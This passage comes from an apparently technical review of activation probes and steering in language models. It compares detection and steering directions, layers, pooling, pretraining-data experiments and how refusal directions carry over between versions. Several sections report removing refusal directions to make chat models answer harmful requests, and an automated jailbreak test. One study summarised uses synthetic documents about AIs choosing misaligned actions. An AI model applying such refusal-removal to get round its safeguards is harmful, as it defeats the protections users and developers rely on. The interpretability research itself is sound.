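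K = average over sentences of Σ p₀(word) · log(p₀(word) / p_s(word))

K is 0 if steering leaves the predictions unchanged. Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same small K, the value that the mean difference produces at a = 0.1 (0.01 in Gemma). Few of the tested strengths gave exactly this K, so they interpolated between the nearest two. K is measured only on neutral text, so side effects on the task itself could still differ between directions.

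In all six combinations of model and concept, detection AUROC peaked at 0.96 to 0.98 close to λ = τ and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest between 10τ and 316τ, much nearer the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect, but for sentiment the best probe had about the same effect as the mean difference.

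For sentiment, a direction partway along the series also steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference. But Sadeghi and Becker had fitted these directions on the first 120 words of each review and steered on prompts with only the first 24 words. When they used the short prompts for both fitting and steering, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The gap between the best detector and the best steering vector remained in every case.

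They then repeated the test at ten depths in each model, for 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer at all. In 55 of the 59, the range of near-best steering directions did not overlap the range of near-best probes, although the criterion allows overlap. Since layers of one model have much in common, these results are closer to six consistent cases than to 59 independent ones.

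### Why a good detector can be a poor steering vector

An activation might have two coordinates, the first containing the concept plus some noise and the second containing only the same noise. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the noise, so the best detector is the direction (1, −1). But steering along that direction also changes the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect.

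An identity that Sadeghi and Becker use makes this general. Let d be the mean difference, π the share of texts with the concept, and Σ_h the covariance of all activations, both classes together. This total covariance is the scatter within the classes plus the scatter between them:

Σ_h = Σ + π(1 − π)d dᵀ

Multiplying by the Fisher direction w = Σ⁻¹d gives

Σ_h w = (1 + π(1 − π)dᵀΣ⁻¹d) d

The left side is the covariance of each coordinate with the probe's score, and the right side is a multiple of d. So high-scoring texts differ from low-scoring texts along the mean difference d, even though the probe computes the score along w.

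In the example from the first section, the mean difference is (2, 1), the variances are 4 and 0.25, and the Fisher direction is (0.5, 4). If the classes are the same size, the factor in brackets is 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2.25, and Σ_h w is (4.5, 2.25), which points in the same direction as the mean difference.

The identity describes the statistics of activations, not how later layers use them, so it can't guarantee that the mean difference steers well. Sadeghi and Becker tested the assumption that only the part of a push along the mean difference, d, changes behaviour. For truthfulness at λ = τ, the assumption predicts that steering with the probe has 38% of the mean difference's effect in Llama, 33% in Qwen and 33% in Gemma. They measured 21%, 25% and 64%. The assumption explains why the best probe steers poorly in Llama and Qwen. In Gemma, the measured effect is almost twice the prediction, so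 either something outside the mean difference must also affect behaviour, or much of the mean difference must have no effect.

Gemma's mean difference is nearly useless as a detector, with an AUROC of 0.596 for truthfulness and 0.631 for sentiment, but it still steers the model. At the fixed budget, it raised the log-likelihood margin of true answers by 0.56, compared with 0.60 in Qwen and 0.33 in Llama. (A rise of 0.56 makes the true answer 1.75 times as likely relative to the strongest false one.) Sadeghi and Becker's explanation is that most of the vector's length lies along directions that carry no information about the concept. This part dominates the probe's score but seems to have little influence on behaviour.

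On Gemma, a truthfulness probe that corrects for scatter reaches 0.968. A mean-difference probe trained on the same data scores so much lower that someone who compared the three models using only that method would conclude that Gemma barely represents truthfulness.

Braun found that steering tends to be unreliable when the training differences disagree, and also when positive and negative examples are poorly separated along the steering vector. In Gemma the separation is poor, but steering works about as well as in Qwen. These results are compatible because Braun ranked behaviours within one model, and measured both how consistently steering works across prompts and its average effect. But separation along the steering vector seems a poor way to predict which of two models will be easier to steer.

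### The best layer for detection and the best layer for steering

Researchers often find the layer where a probe works best and steer there. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this practice on emotion in three omni-modal models, which take text, audio and images. Their results may not carry over to safety concepts. At each layer, they measured how well a linear probe identified emotions. They also added an emotion direction at each layer and used a separate classifier to measure how much the emotion in the generated text changed.

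The best layer for detection was 7 to 10 layers away from the best layer for steering. In Qwen2.5-Omni (28 layers), detection peaked at layer 27 and steering at layer 20. In Phi-4-Multimodal (32 layers), detection peaked at layer 25 and steering at layer 15. In MiniCPM-o-4.5 (36 layers), detection peaked first, at layer 10, and steering peaked at layer 19.

The paper's headline figure is that steering at the right layers is about 26 times stronger. This comes from comparing steering at four layers at once, which raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.55, with steering at layer 27 alone, which raised it by 0.02, no more than a random direction did. Steering at layer 18 alone raised it by 0.15, about seven times as much as layer 27, but the 95% interval for that effect runs from −0.004 to 0.313. A larger sweep gave 0.19 for layer 18. So layer 18 is probably better than layer 27, but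 by an uncertain amount.

Wang and colleagues call the best steering depth, 48% to 74% of the way through the network, an invariant of the architecture. They base this claim on three models. In MiniCPM, even steering at four layers had no clear effect (0.02, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.12), so the peak in that model may be noise.

Other work doesn't fit the band. In Sadeghi and Becker's sweep, the mean difference steered truthfulness best at 31% of the depth in Llama and 44% in Gemma and Qwen. For sentiment, the peak was at 50% in Gemma and 88% in Llama and Qwen. They scored sentiment by the very next word, which steering in a late layer can affect directly, and this may explain the late peaks. Bajwa and Poesio, who measured the model's judgement of a transcript, chose layers 6 to 10 of 32 for steering high-stakes awareness and sycophancy, about ten layers before the best layers for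 detection. The best steering layer appears to depend on the concept and on how researchers measure the effect, as well as on the model.

### Pooling and surface words

*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways of pooling on 17 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Most of the concepts are features of style or grammar, such as hedging or a bureaucratic tone, but they include toxicity. The best method had an average AUROC of 0.780, and the last token had 0.764. The average gap is small because every method did well on six of the concepts and several others were near chance whatever the method. On the six concepts of medium difficulty, the best method beat the last token by 0.04 to 0.11. Agarwal also reports that building the direction with a related method that normalises each pair of examples, instead of with the mean difference, changed the AUROC by 0.15.

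The benchmark also shows how much the negative examples matter. For seven concepts, including hedging and causation, Agarwal made each negative by removing or replacing the words that mark the concept in a positive passage, which kept the topic and most of the vocabulary the same. For the other ten, the negatives came from different sources. Six concepts were easy for every pooling method to detect, with AUROCs above 0.90, and all six are among those ten. Five of the seven concepts with rewritten negatives were among the hardest, with probes near chance. The two groups also contain different kinds of concept, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives. But we would expect this result if probes do well partly by detecting differences in topic and source, much as a harmfulness probe can respond to full stops.

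Good detection did not lead to good steering in this benchmark either. Most steering effects were close to zero, which Agarwal attributes to a fundamental limit of the representations. The choice of layer could also be a reason. Agarwal picked one layer per model based on how well probes worked there, and in Llama this was the last of 32. If the steering tests also used that layer, there were no later layers to process the change.

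Pooling also makes it hard to compare results between papers. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues scored every token of a text and kept the highest score. When Sadeghi and Becker scored their own texts this way, AUROC fell in all six combinations of model and concept, by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. They had fitted the directions at the last token and did not refit them, so the drop may come more from the mismatch between fitting and scoring than from keeping the highest score.

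### Controls for comparing models

A comparison between models has to rule out these effects of method. Testing every model at the same relative depth isn't enough, because the models' ranking can change with depth. At 31% of the depth, Sadeghi and Becker's mean difference steered truthfulness most strongly in Llama, with an effect of 0.46 against 0.27 in Qwen and 0.25 in Gemma. At 44%, the effect was weakest in Llama, at 0.33 against 0.60 and 0.56. Researchers should search each model's layers separately for detection and for steering, using data that they keep out of the test. The choice of layer matters less for detection. From three-eighths of the depth upward, the best probe's AUROC varied by no more than 0.04 between layers of the same model.

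The pooling method should be the same in every model, and a result is more reliable if it holds under more than one method. In Agarwal's benchmark, switching from the best method to the last token more than tripled the largest gap between the three models' average AUROCs, from 0.008 to 0.026. Angles between directions are at least as sensitive to pooling, since Llorente-Saguer found that two pooling methods gave harm directions 73 degrees apart in the same model.

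The wording and format of the prompt also change the score. Sadeghi and Becker's main truthfulness prompt begins with an instruction to answer literally and to decline when unsure. Removing this instruction and replacing the space before the answer with a line break reduced the effect of the mean difference from 0.56 to 0.19 in Gemma but only from 0.33 to 0.25 in Llama, which put Gemma behind Llama. Braun compared seven types of training prompt and found that the resulting vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. If two models' prompts differed, the angle between their directions is therefore weak evidence about how the models differ.

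Steering strength needs a common unit across models because their activations differ in size. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, the typical activation length was about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. Scaling the steering vector to the activation length helps, but a vector a tenth of that length still had about 100 times the side effect in Gemma. Setting the strength by a fixed limit on side effects avoids this problem.

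Effects also need to be measured on a common scale, and dividing by the gap between two classes doesn't always provide one. Steering with Bajwa and Poesio's mean difference for high-stakes awareness gave NIEs from −4.30 to 1.57 on data like its training data, a range of 5.87 gaps. D can only range from −1 to 1, so the gap between the unsteered model's answers for the two classes must have been at most 0.34. The same shift would give a smaller NIE in a model that answered the question better, because the gap would be larger.

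Steering in random directions shows how much of an effect steering in any direction would have. Sadeghi and Becker steered the three models towards saying "I don't know" to factual questions. Among questions the models got wrong and answered inconsistently, this raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Among questions the models first got wrong but answered correctly when sampled again, steering corrected 11% in Llama, 3% in Qwen and 3% in Gemma. This is weak evidence that steering helps Llama recall facts, because random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, and there were only 33 to 71 such questions in each model.

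Finally, the models need the same out-of-distribution test. Bajwa and Poesio's attention probe for high stakes caught 94% of positives at a 1% false-positive rate on data like its training data, but 7% on real conversations. Two models could both score near the maximum on the first test and get very different scores on the second.

A difference in method can easily be mistaken for a difference between models, as Bajwa and Poesio's comparison with earlier work shows. Their attention probe had an AUROC of 0.755 on the real conversations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reported about 0.96 on conversations from the same source, using a 70-billion-parameter model. Bajwa and Poesio consider model size the most plausible explanation, but they also cite McKenzie and colleagues' test of one probe in models of 8, 27 and 70 billion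 parameters, where the scores were 0.887, 0.913 and 0.916. The increase from the smallest model to the largest was only about 0.03, a small part of the 0.2 gap between the studies. The two studies also chose their layers differently, and Bajwa and Poesio left out the chat template's tokens, which had made up 53% of the tokens in a training example.

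## Experiments on pretraining data and pretraining checkpoints

To measure how pretraining text affects a direction, researchers have to train several models from scratch that differ only in that text. Comparing Llama with Qwen can't isolate the effect, because those models also differ in architecture and post-training. If the directions differ more across texts than between two runs on the same text, the text is the cause. Each run is expensive, so these experiments use only a few small models.

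Researchers can use less compute by comparing checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training, from a single training run. This can show when a direction appears but not why, because by each later checkpoint the model has trained for more steps and on more of every kind of text.

### Adding toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on mixtures of C4, a filtered web corpus with little toxic text, and posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice, with different random seeds.

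They expected toxic text to help because under superposition a rare concept may have to share its direction with commoner ones. They define the entanglement of concept i, whose direction v_i has length 1, as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i·v_j|

With N directions in M dimensions, the largest overlap between any two directions is at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)). For three concepts in a plane, this gives 0.5, the overlap in the earlier example.

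The first test of the idea used a toy transformer with a four-dimensional residual stream. Its training text came from three artificial sources, each cycling through the same four symbols in a different way. That makes 12 distinct sequences, for which the formula gives 0.43. When one source was rare, the directions for its sequences were more entangled than those for the others. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the others' level of around 0.8.

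In Olmo-1B, the researchers measured probe accuracy instead of entanglement. They fitted one probe to each of the model's 384 attention heads at the last token, using 8,960 statements from Toxigen, a machine-generated dataset about minority groups with human ratings of toxicity. They then compared the model trained without 4chan text to the one trained with 25%. Average accuracy was higher with 4chan text, with a 95% interval of 0.67 to 1.18 for the difference, presumably in percentage points. More heads also had unusually accurate probes. This increase could matter more than the average, because the researchers steered with inference-time intervention, which acts only on the heads with the most accurate probes.

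They steered 30 heads at three strengths and had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two datasets, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts. Perspective API, an automated tool, scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. To measure damage, they recorded the models' prediction loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

| Steering | Share of 4chan text | Toxicity, Toxigen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
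|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 0% | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak | 10% | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 0% | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Medium | 10% | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 0% | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Strong | 10% | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model pretrained on 10% toxic text from 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. Weak steering raised both models' loss by 0.03, but it left the model trained on toxic text much less toxic than the clean one on Toxigen and somewhat less toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts.

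Comparing the models at equal steering strength is unfair at the higher settings, because strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the model pretrained with toxic text and by only 0.28 in the clean one. A rise of 0.61 means that the model gives the correct next token about 54% of its former probability, on a geometric average. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the model with toxic text and strong steering of the clean model, which have similar losses (2.85 and 2.88). The model with toxic text then has much lower toxicity on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8), but no lower on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3). The probes were trained on Toxigen, and if the steering directions came from the same data, Toxigen is also the easier test for them.

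### Where more toxic text stopped helping

At every steering strength, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%, then rose again at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's level. Without steering, toxicity kept rising up to a share of 20%. The toy experiment does not predict this turning point, since entanglement only fell as the rare source became more common. Perhaps more toxic text makes the direction easier to use but also leaves more toxicity for steering to remove.

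Li and colleagues compared probes only at the two extremes, 0% and 25% toxic pretraining data, so the probe results leave this question open. They also asked each model directly whether texts were toxic, and the answers improved with every increase in toxic data, including increases past 10%. Better detection therefore doesn't seem to imply better steering here either, as in the tests within one model.

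As with steering, toxicity after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training, fell and then rose as the share of toxic pretraining text increased. For models with 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% toxic text, toxicity after DPO was 38.9, 33.9, 27.5, 26.9 and 29.3 on Toxigen, and 29.7, 19.9, 13.0, 13.2 and 16.0 on Real Toxicity Prompts. Toxic pretraining helped supervised fine-tuning far less, with a lowest Toxigen score of 37.5, compared with 39.3 for the clean model. On Real Toxicity Prompts, DPO on the model with 10% toxic text gave a slightly lower score than medium steering (13.0 against 14.3), with a smaller increase in loss.

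Other abilities hardly changed. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 51% or 52% for every mixture. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 31.2% without toxic text to 32.8% with 20% toxic text, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. But random guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so these models had little ability to lose. Testing a larger model would be more informative.

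A small test also measured resistance to attack, using an automated search for text that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests in the model with 10% toxic text and on 46% in the clean one. The difference of 15 requests could easily be chance.

### How far one small model and one concept can go

The experiment is good evidence that adding 4chan posts made toxicity easier to steer in Olmo-1B. The broader claim, that removing examples of a bad behaviour leaves its direction entangled with others, needs more support, partly because the entanglement result comes from a model with four dimensions. Less entanglement would explain the higher probe accuracy and easier steering in Olmo-1B, but so could other changes, such as a wider gap between toxic and harmless activations.

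It is also unclear which property of the 4chan posts made the difference. They are toxic, but they are also informal, argumentative and unlike most of C4, and adding them made the training set up to 28% larger. A control with the same amount of polite forum posts would separate the effect of toxicity from that of variety. In Jiang and colleagues' account, a concept gets one consistent linear direction only if it appears in enough different contexts during training, so variety alone could help.

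Toxicity is probably also well suited to this design because it often shows in word choice and is common online. Deception has no distinctive vocabulary, and a large source of text labelled as deceptive would be hard to find. Li and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to other alignment-related features, and they advise practitioners to find the best share of toxic text by experiment. The 10% figure comes from a model of this size trained on about 20 billion tokens.

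### How often a model must see a fact

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead studied training text by counting what is in it. They covered 24 factual relations, such as which instrument a musician plays, and used three models whose training text is public: OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

"Linear" has a different meaning here than it does for a probe. After "Miles Davis plays the", the model has to get from its vector s for Miles Davis, at a middle layer, to the final vector o from which it predicts "trumpet". Many layers lie in between, and their computation is not linear. The researchers tested whether a single linear map can nevertheless stand in for it:

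o ≈ W s + b

They estimated W and b from eight examples of each relation, by measuring how small changes in s affect o, and then rescaled W. Their main score, causality, is the share of edits based on the map that change the model's answer to the intended one. For instance, an edit to the vector for Miles Davis should make the model say that he plays the guitar.

To relate this score to the data, they counted how often the two terms of each fact appeared in the same training sequence. For the OLMo models, they counted at eight checkpoints between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens. A relation's causality had a correlation of 0.82 with its average count. In OLMo-7B, relations had an average causality above 0.9 once their terms had co-occurred about 1,000 times. The threshold was about 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. It made little difference when in pretraining the model reached this count.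 Relations that were common enough by the first checkpoint already had a good linear map there.

The higher threshold in OLMo-1B suggests that smaller models need more examples, but three models are too few to establish this, as Merullo and colleagues acknowledge. They also did not control frequency, and common relations, such as countries and their largest cities, may also be simpler than rare ones. Following one relation through the checkpoints doesn't isolate the effect of frequency either, because the relation's count grows with the amount of training. A causal test would add or remove mentions of particular facts and retrain the model.

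There is some evidence that the link carries over between models. The researchers trained a regression on OLMo-7B to predict how often a term occurs in the training text from the quality of the model's linear maps, then applied it to GPT-J. Its estimate of the answer term's count was correct to within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a regression on the model's answer probabilities and accuracy, and 31% for always guessing the average.

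A model can also recall a fact without having a good linear map for it. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time, but the map's causality was only 44%. The stars and their constellations co-occurred about 21 times on average in the pretraining data. A failed linear test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information, particularly if the information is rare.

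It would be a mistake to apply the thresholds to safety concepts, because harmfulness isn't a pair of terms and there is no obvious thing to count. A map from each subject to its own answer is more complicated than a single direction. The toxicity experiment also used much larger amounts. A 5% share of 4chan text is roughly a billion tokens, which must contain far more than a few thousand toxic remarks, yet steering still improved when the share rose from 5% to 10%. In both studies, more examples went with a more usable linear structure, at least up to a point.

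### Harmfulness directions across checkpoints

In exploratory, unreviewed experiments, researchers studied representations of harmfulness in 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from the random starting weights to the finished chat model. They fitted mean-difference directions at layer 15 for seven kinds of harm, including violence, financial crime and privacy violations. The harmful and harmless prompts came from two different datasets.

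On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, AUROC was around 0.9 or higher even near initialisation, before the model could have learned what harm is. Even with random weights, a model's activations contain information about which words occurred in the prompt. If harmful prompts use different words from harmless ones, a linear probe can use that information to separate them, much as Alain and Bengio's probes could classify digits from the activations of an untrained network.

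Further tests removed these cues step by step. Rewording the test prompts lowered the early AUROC to between roughly 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm, but it stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy. The strictest test paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one that had the same structure and differed only in the harmful content. AUROC was then close to chance for the untrained model and rose during training, as one would expect if the model gradually learns the concept. When the harmless prompts were also paraphrased, which gave them a different sentence structure from the harmful ones, the early AUROC was high again.

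However, the AUROC of a truthfulness direction fitted to statements about cities began low and rose during pretraining. This pattern may be due more to the data than to truthfulness itself, since true and false statements about cities use much the same words.

An untrained copy of the model is therefore an easy control for any probe. If a harmfulness probe scores 0.95 in a trained model and 0.92 in the same architecture with random weights, we can learn very little from the test set about what training contributed. Comparing two trained models on such a test set is hardly more useful, because both can score well on vocabulary alone.

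The seven directions also changed together. Their similarity to a general harm direction became fairly stable within about the first thousand steps. The directions for violence, financial crime, drugs and other non-violent crime formed a cluster, and the privacy direction was separate from it. The average activation for harmless prompts shifted at the same points in training as the averages for harmful prompts, which suggests that training was rearranging the whole activation space more than developing each harm direction separately.

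Part of the similarity between the directions comes from how they were built. Each one is the average for a kind of harm minus an average over prompts from the same harmless dataset. Suppose the averages for violence, privacy and harmless prompts are a, b and c, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. The two harm directions are a − c and b − c. Their dot product is |c|² = 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine similarity is 1/2, an angle of only 60 degrees, even though a and b are unrelated. Some of the clustering was visible at initialisation, before the model had learned anything. Differences in similarity between pairs, such as the distance of privacy from the rest, are more informative than the overall level of similarity.

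To test whether early directions affect behaviour, the researchers added directions from six checkpoints to the activations of the finished chat model and measured how often it refused. Without steering, it refused about 31% of a mixture of harmful and harmless questions. Directions from the earliest checkpoints made its text incoherent, and scaling them to a comparable size didn't give reliable control over refusal. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards, out of more than 900,000 steps in the main stage of pretraining, had modest effects of the expected kind. Directions taken after post-training worked much better. Steering towards harmfulness could make the model refuse nearly everything, but steering away from it reduced refusals only a little, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal are separate.

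This test depends on both whether the early model had a usable direction and whether that direction still works in the final model. If later training rotated the activation space, a direction that was usable in the early model would fail. The results therefore show how early in training a direction can be taken and still work in the final model, which could be well after the model first had a usable direction.

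### When steering begins to work

Steering each checkpoint with its own direction avoids that problem. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for six emotions in CrystalCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model. They took a checkpoint every 15,000 steps and briefly instruction-tuned each one so it could hold a conversation. They derived a direction for each emotion from pairs of short scenarios and added it to the top ten layers. ChatGPT rated how strongly the replies expressed the emotion.

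Steering towards anger had no noticeable effect until about 68% of the way through training, and then the effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable fairly early, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later and responded weakly. Earlier checkpoints could already express anger when prompted to, so the model could produce the behaviour before this method could steer it.

In a second test, the researchers steered towards correct answers on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Steering lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at later ones, though on two of the sets accuracy rose only at the last checkpoint.

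The sharp rise in steerability for anger may be an artifact of the method. She et al. used one steering strength for all checkpoints. If activations change in size during training, that strength is greater relative to the activations at some checkpoints than at others, which alone could produce a sharp rise. The ratings also used the finished chat model's steered replies as the standard for a score of 10, which favours later checkpoints that write in a similar way. Searching over strengths at each checkpoint, with a limit on side effects, would better test when anger becomes steerable.

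Even if this timing is right for CrystalCoder, there is no reason to expect harmfulness to become steerable at the same stage, since the six emotions became steerable at different stages within one model. The result also doesn't show whether anger becomes steerable because the model has been trained on enough angry text or because it has improved generally. Distinguishing these explanations would require a second training run with a different amount of angry text.

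### Filtered and alignment-oriented pretraining

Several recent experiments change the pretraining text for safety reasons. They would be ideal for studying directions, but their best-known results so far concern behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave worse because their pretraining text includes so much about AI systems behaving badly. They trained four base models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on text filtered with a blocklist, which removed most discussion of AI and about 9% of the pretraining documents. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one model's documents the AI systems chose the aligned action, and in the other's they chose the misaligned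 action.

Each test question gave the model a scenario and two possible actions, one of them misaligned. "Articles" questions came from the same scenarios as the synthetic documents, and each had thousands of matching documents. "Textbook" questions had no matching documents. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Articles questions | Textbook questions |
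|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding aligned examples worked far better than removing misaligned ones. The effect of adding aligned examples carried over to questions without matching documents, but the effect of adding misaligned examples did not. The rise from 45% to 51% is also small enough to treat with caution, since each model was trained only once. After identical post-training, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with aligned examples chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

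After post-training, the model trained on misaligned examples was also less misaligned than the ordinary model. This resembles the toxicity experiment, where the model trained on more toxic text was more toxic at first but easier to correct. Tice and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may explain both results.

The results don't show whether the aligned documents changed the model's directions for deception or harm. A model could keep the same deception direction and still become less likely to choose the deceptive option, just as steering can change an answer without changing the weights that represent the concept. The direction could also have changed without affecting these two-way choices.

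Filtering pretraining data may affect knowledge and behaviour differently. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats can leave a model ignorant of the subject even after someone tampers with the model. Filtering out toxic or generally harmful text doesn't seem to protect as well against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, possibly because a few examples are enough to teach a model to be rude or compliant, while dangerous biology consists of many specific facts that a model can't reconstruct without having read them. If so, filtering could make a probe for dangerous biological knowledge less useful, because there is less knowledge to detect, but leave a harmfulness probe mostly unaffected. This is a guess about activations based on behavioural evidence, and it needs a direct test.

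One such test could use the four variants that Tice and colleagues released partly so that others could probe and steer them. Researchers could fit the same deception probe in each variant, with prompts matched for vocabulary and an untrained copy as a control, to see whether the documents changed how well the concept can be detected. They could also steer each variant under the same limit on side effects to see whether the documents changed how well the concept can be controlled. Each variant was trained only once, however, so small differences could come from the random seed.

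## Base, instruction-tuned and refusal-removed versions compared

Developers often release a base model together with its chat version, and other people publish copies with the refusals removed, so researchers can compare these versions without training any models themselves. They run the same texts through each version, fit a direction for a concept in each, and test whether a direction from one version works in another. The result depends heavily on the concept. Directions for truthfulness mostly still work after post-training, while directions for refusal often do not.

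### Truthfulness before and after post-training

Du and colleagues compared the base, SFT and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and the base and Instruct versions of Mistral-7B. They fitted mean-difference directions for truthfulness at the last token of short true and false statements. Each time, they trained on five sets of statements and tested on a sixth about a different subject, such as chemical symbols or inventors' home countries.

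The directions from the three Llama versions had high cosine similarities with one another, and the base model's probe also worked on the tuned models. Its accuracy on Llama Instruct's activations ranged from 2.3 percentage points below that of Instruct's own probe to 3.8 points above, depending on the test set. For Mistral, the range was from 0.2 points below to 4.7 points above.

Steering gave the same result. The researchers asked each model whether a statement was true and added the direction to flip the answer. For false statements, let P be the average probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" without steering, and P_s the same quantity with steering. The intervention effect is

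IE = (P_s − P) / (1 − P)

The effect is 0 if steering changes nothing and 1 if the model becomes certain that the false statements are true. For true statements, the formula is reversed. On statements about cities, the base model's direction had an effect of 0.90 in Llama Instruct, and Instruct's own direction had one of 0.88. The two effects differed by at most 0.04 on all six test sets.

These conditions are favourable because the statements are short, unambiguous and about facts a model learns during pretraining. The result may not carry over to longer claims or to a model that misleads a user.

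Du and colleagues also copied whole activations between versions. While one version read a false statement, they replaced one of its activations with another version's activation for a matching true statement. Copying from the base model into a tuned one nearly always moved the answer towards "TRUE", but copying from a tuned model into the base one often failed. Tuned models therefore still respond to the base model's representations of facts, but seem to have developed some of their own that the base model can't use.

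### Refusal directions carry over less well

Du and colleagues fitted refusal directions to 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, tried every layer and several token positions, and kept the most effective direction for each model. They removed that direction while the model read harmful requests, or added it while the model read harmless ones. The table gives the share of 100 requests that each version of Llama-3.1-8B refused. They counted a reply as a refusal if it had a phrase such as "I can't" at the start.

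| Steered model | Source of direction | Harmful requests refused, direction removed | Harmless requests refused, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No steering | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| SFT | No steering | 99% | 1% |
| SFT | SFT | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | No steering | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 36% | 98% |
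| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |

The base direction has almost no effect in Instruct, but adding it to the SFT version leads to more refusals than adding it to the base model. The SFT direction removes far more refusals in Instruct than in the SFT version it came from. So the effect depends on both the direction and the model it is applied to. Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT version is unusually prone to refusing and that preference training made Instruct less so. But Meta did not build Instruct from this SFT version, so the comparison can't show what preference training did.

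Du and colleagues repeated the test with two more families. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the base model's direction lowered the tuned model's refusals of harmful requests only from 98% to 87%, while removing the tuned model's own direction lowered them to 0%. In Qwen-1.5-0.5B, removing the base direction lowered refusals from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached by removing the tuned model's own direction. They count both families as failed transfers, but the Qwen removal result looks more like a success. Adding the base direction worked poorly in both families. It made the tuned models refuse 27% of harmless requests in Qwen and 9% in Gemma, compared with 68% and 75% for their own directions.

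The cosine similarity between Llama's base and tuned refusal directions was very low. Post-training may have built a new direction, but some of the difference may come from comparing a harmfulness direction with a refusal direction. The best direction came from the fourth token from the end in the base model, the second from the end in the SFT version and the last in Instruct. The base model's prompt ended with a line break and "Assistant:", so its token was probably at or near the end of the user's request, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations in chat models group by harmfulness more than by refusal. Token position can't explain the weak transfer in Gemma, where both directions came from the last token at the same layer.

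Transfer seems to work better from tuned models to base models than the other way. Du and colleagues give no figures of their own for this and rely on a 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues, *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, which found that refusal directions from tuned models also control refusal in base models. The asymmetry may arise because a base model can already write refusals, as the 21% in the table shows, so strong steering can trigger them. Its own activations for harmful requests may not lie far along the direction that triggers refusals.

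### Recognising harm without refusing

Training a base model to predict the next word encourages it to represent truth and harm, as Jiang and colleagues' theory implies. It does much less to make the model refuse harmful requests, so the model has to learn refusal in post-training.

Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest that chat models recognise harm and decide whether to refuse in separate steps, and that the decision to refuse is visible mainly at the closing tokens of the chat template. If recognition comes first, post-training can change the decision without changing recognition. A model can also recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it.

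Refusal-removed models allow a direct test, since they should still recognise harm. Llorente-Saguer fitted probes in the base, tuned and refusal-removed versions of four small models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The test set had 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts, many of them from datasets that played no part in the fitting. The best method starts from the mean difference and adjusts the direction w to maximise

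average over pairs of 1 / (1 + e^−w·(x_harmful − x_harmless))

Each pair has one harmful and one harmless prompt, and its term is close to 1 when the harmful prompt scores clearly higher. The average over pairs is therefore a smooth version of AUROC. The table gives this method's AUROC and its TPR at 1% FPR.

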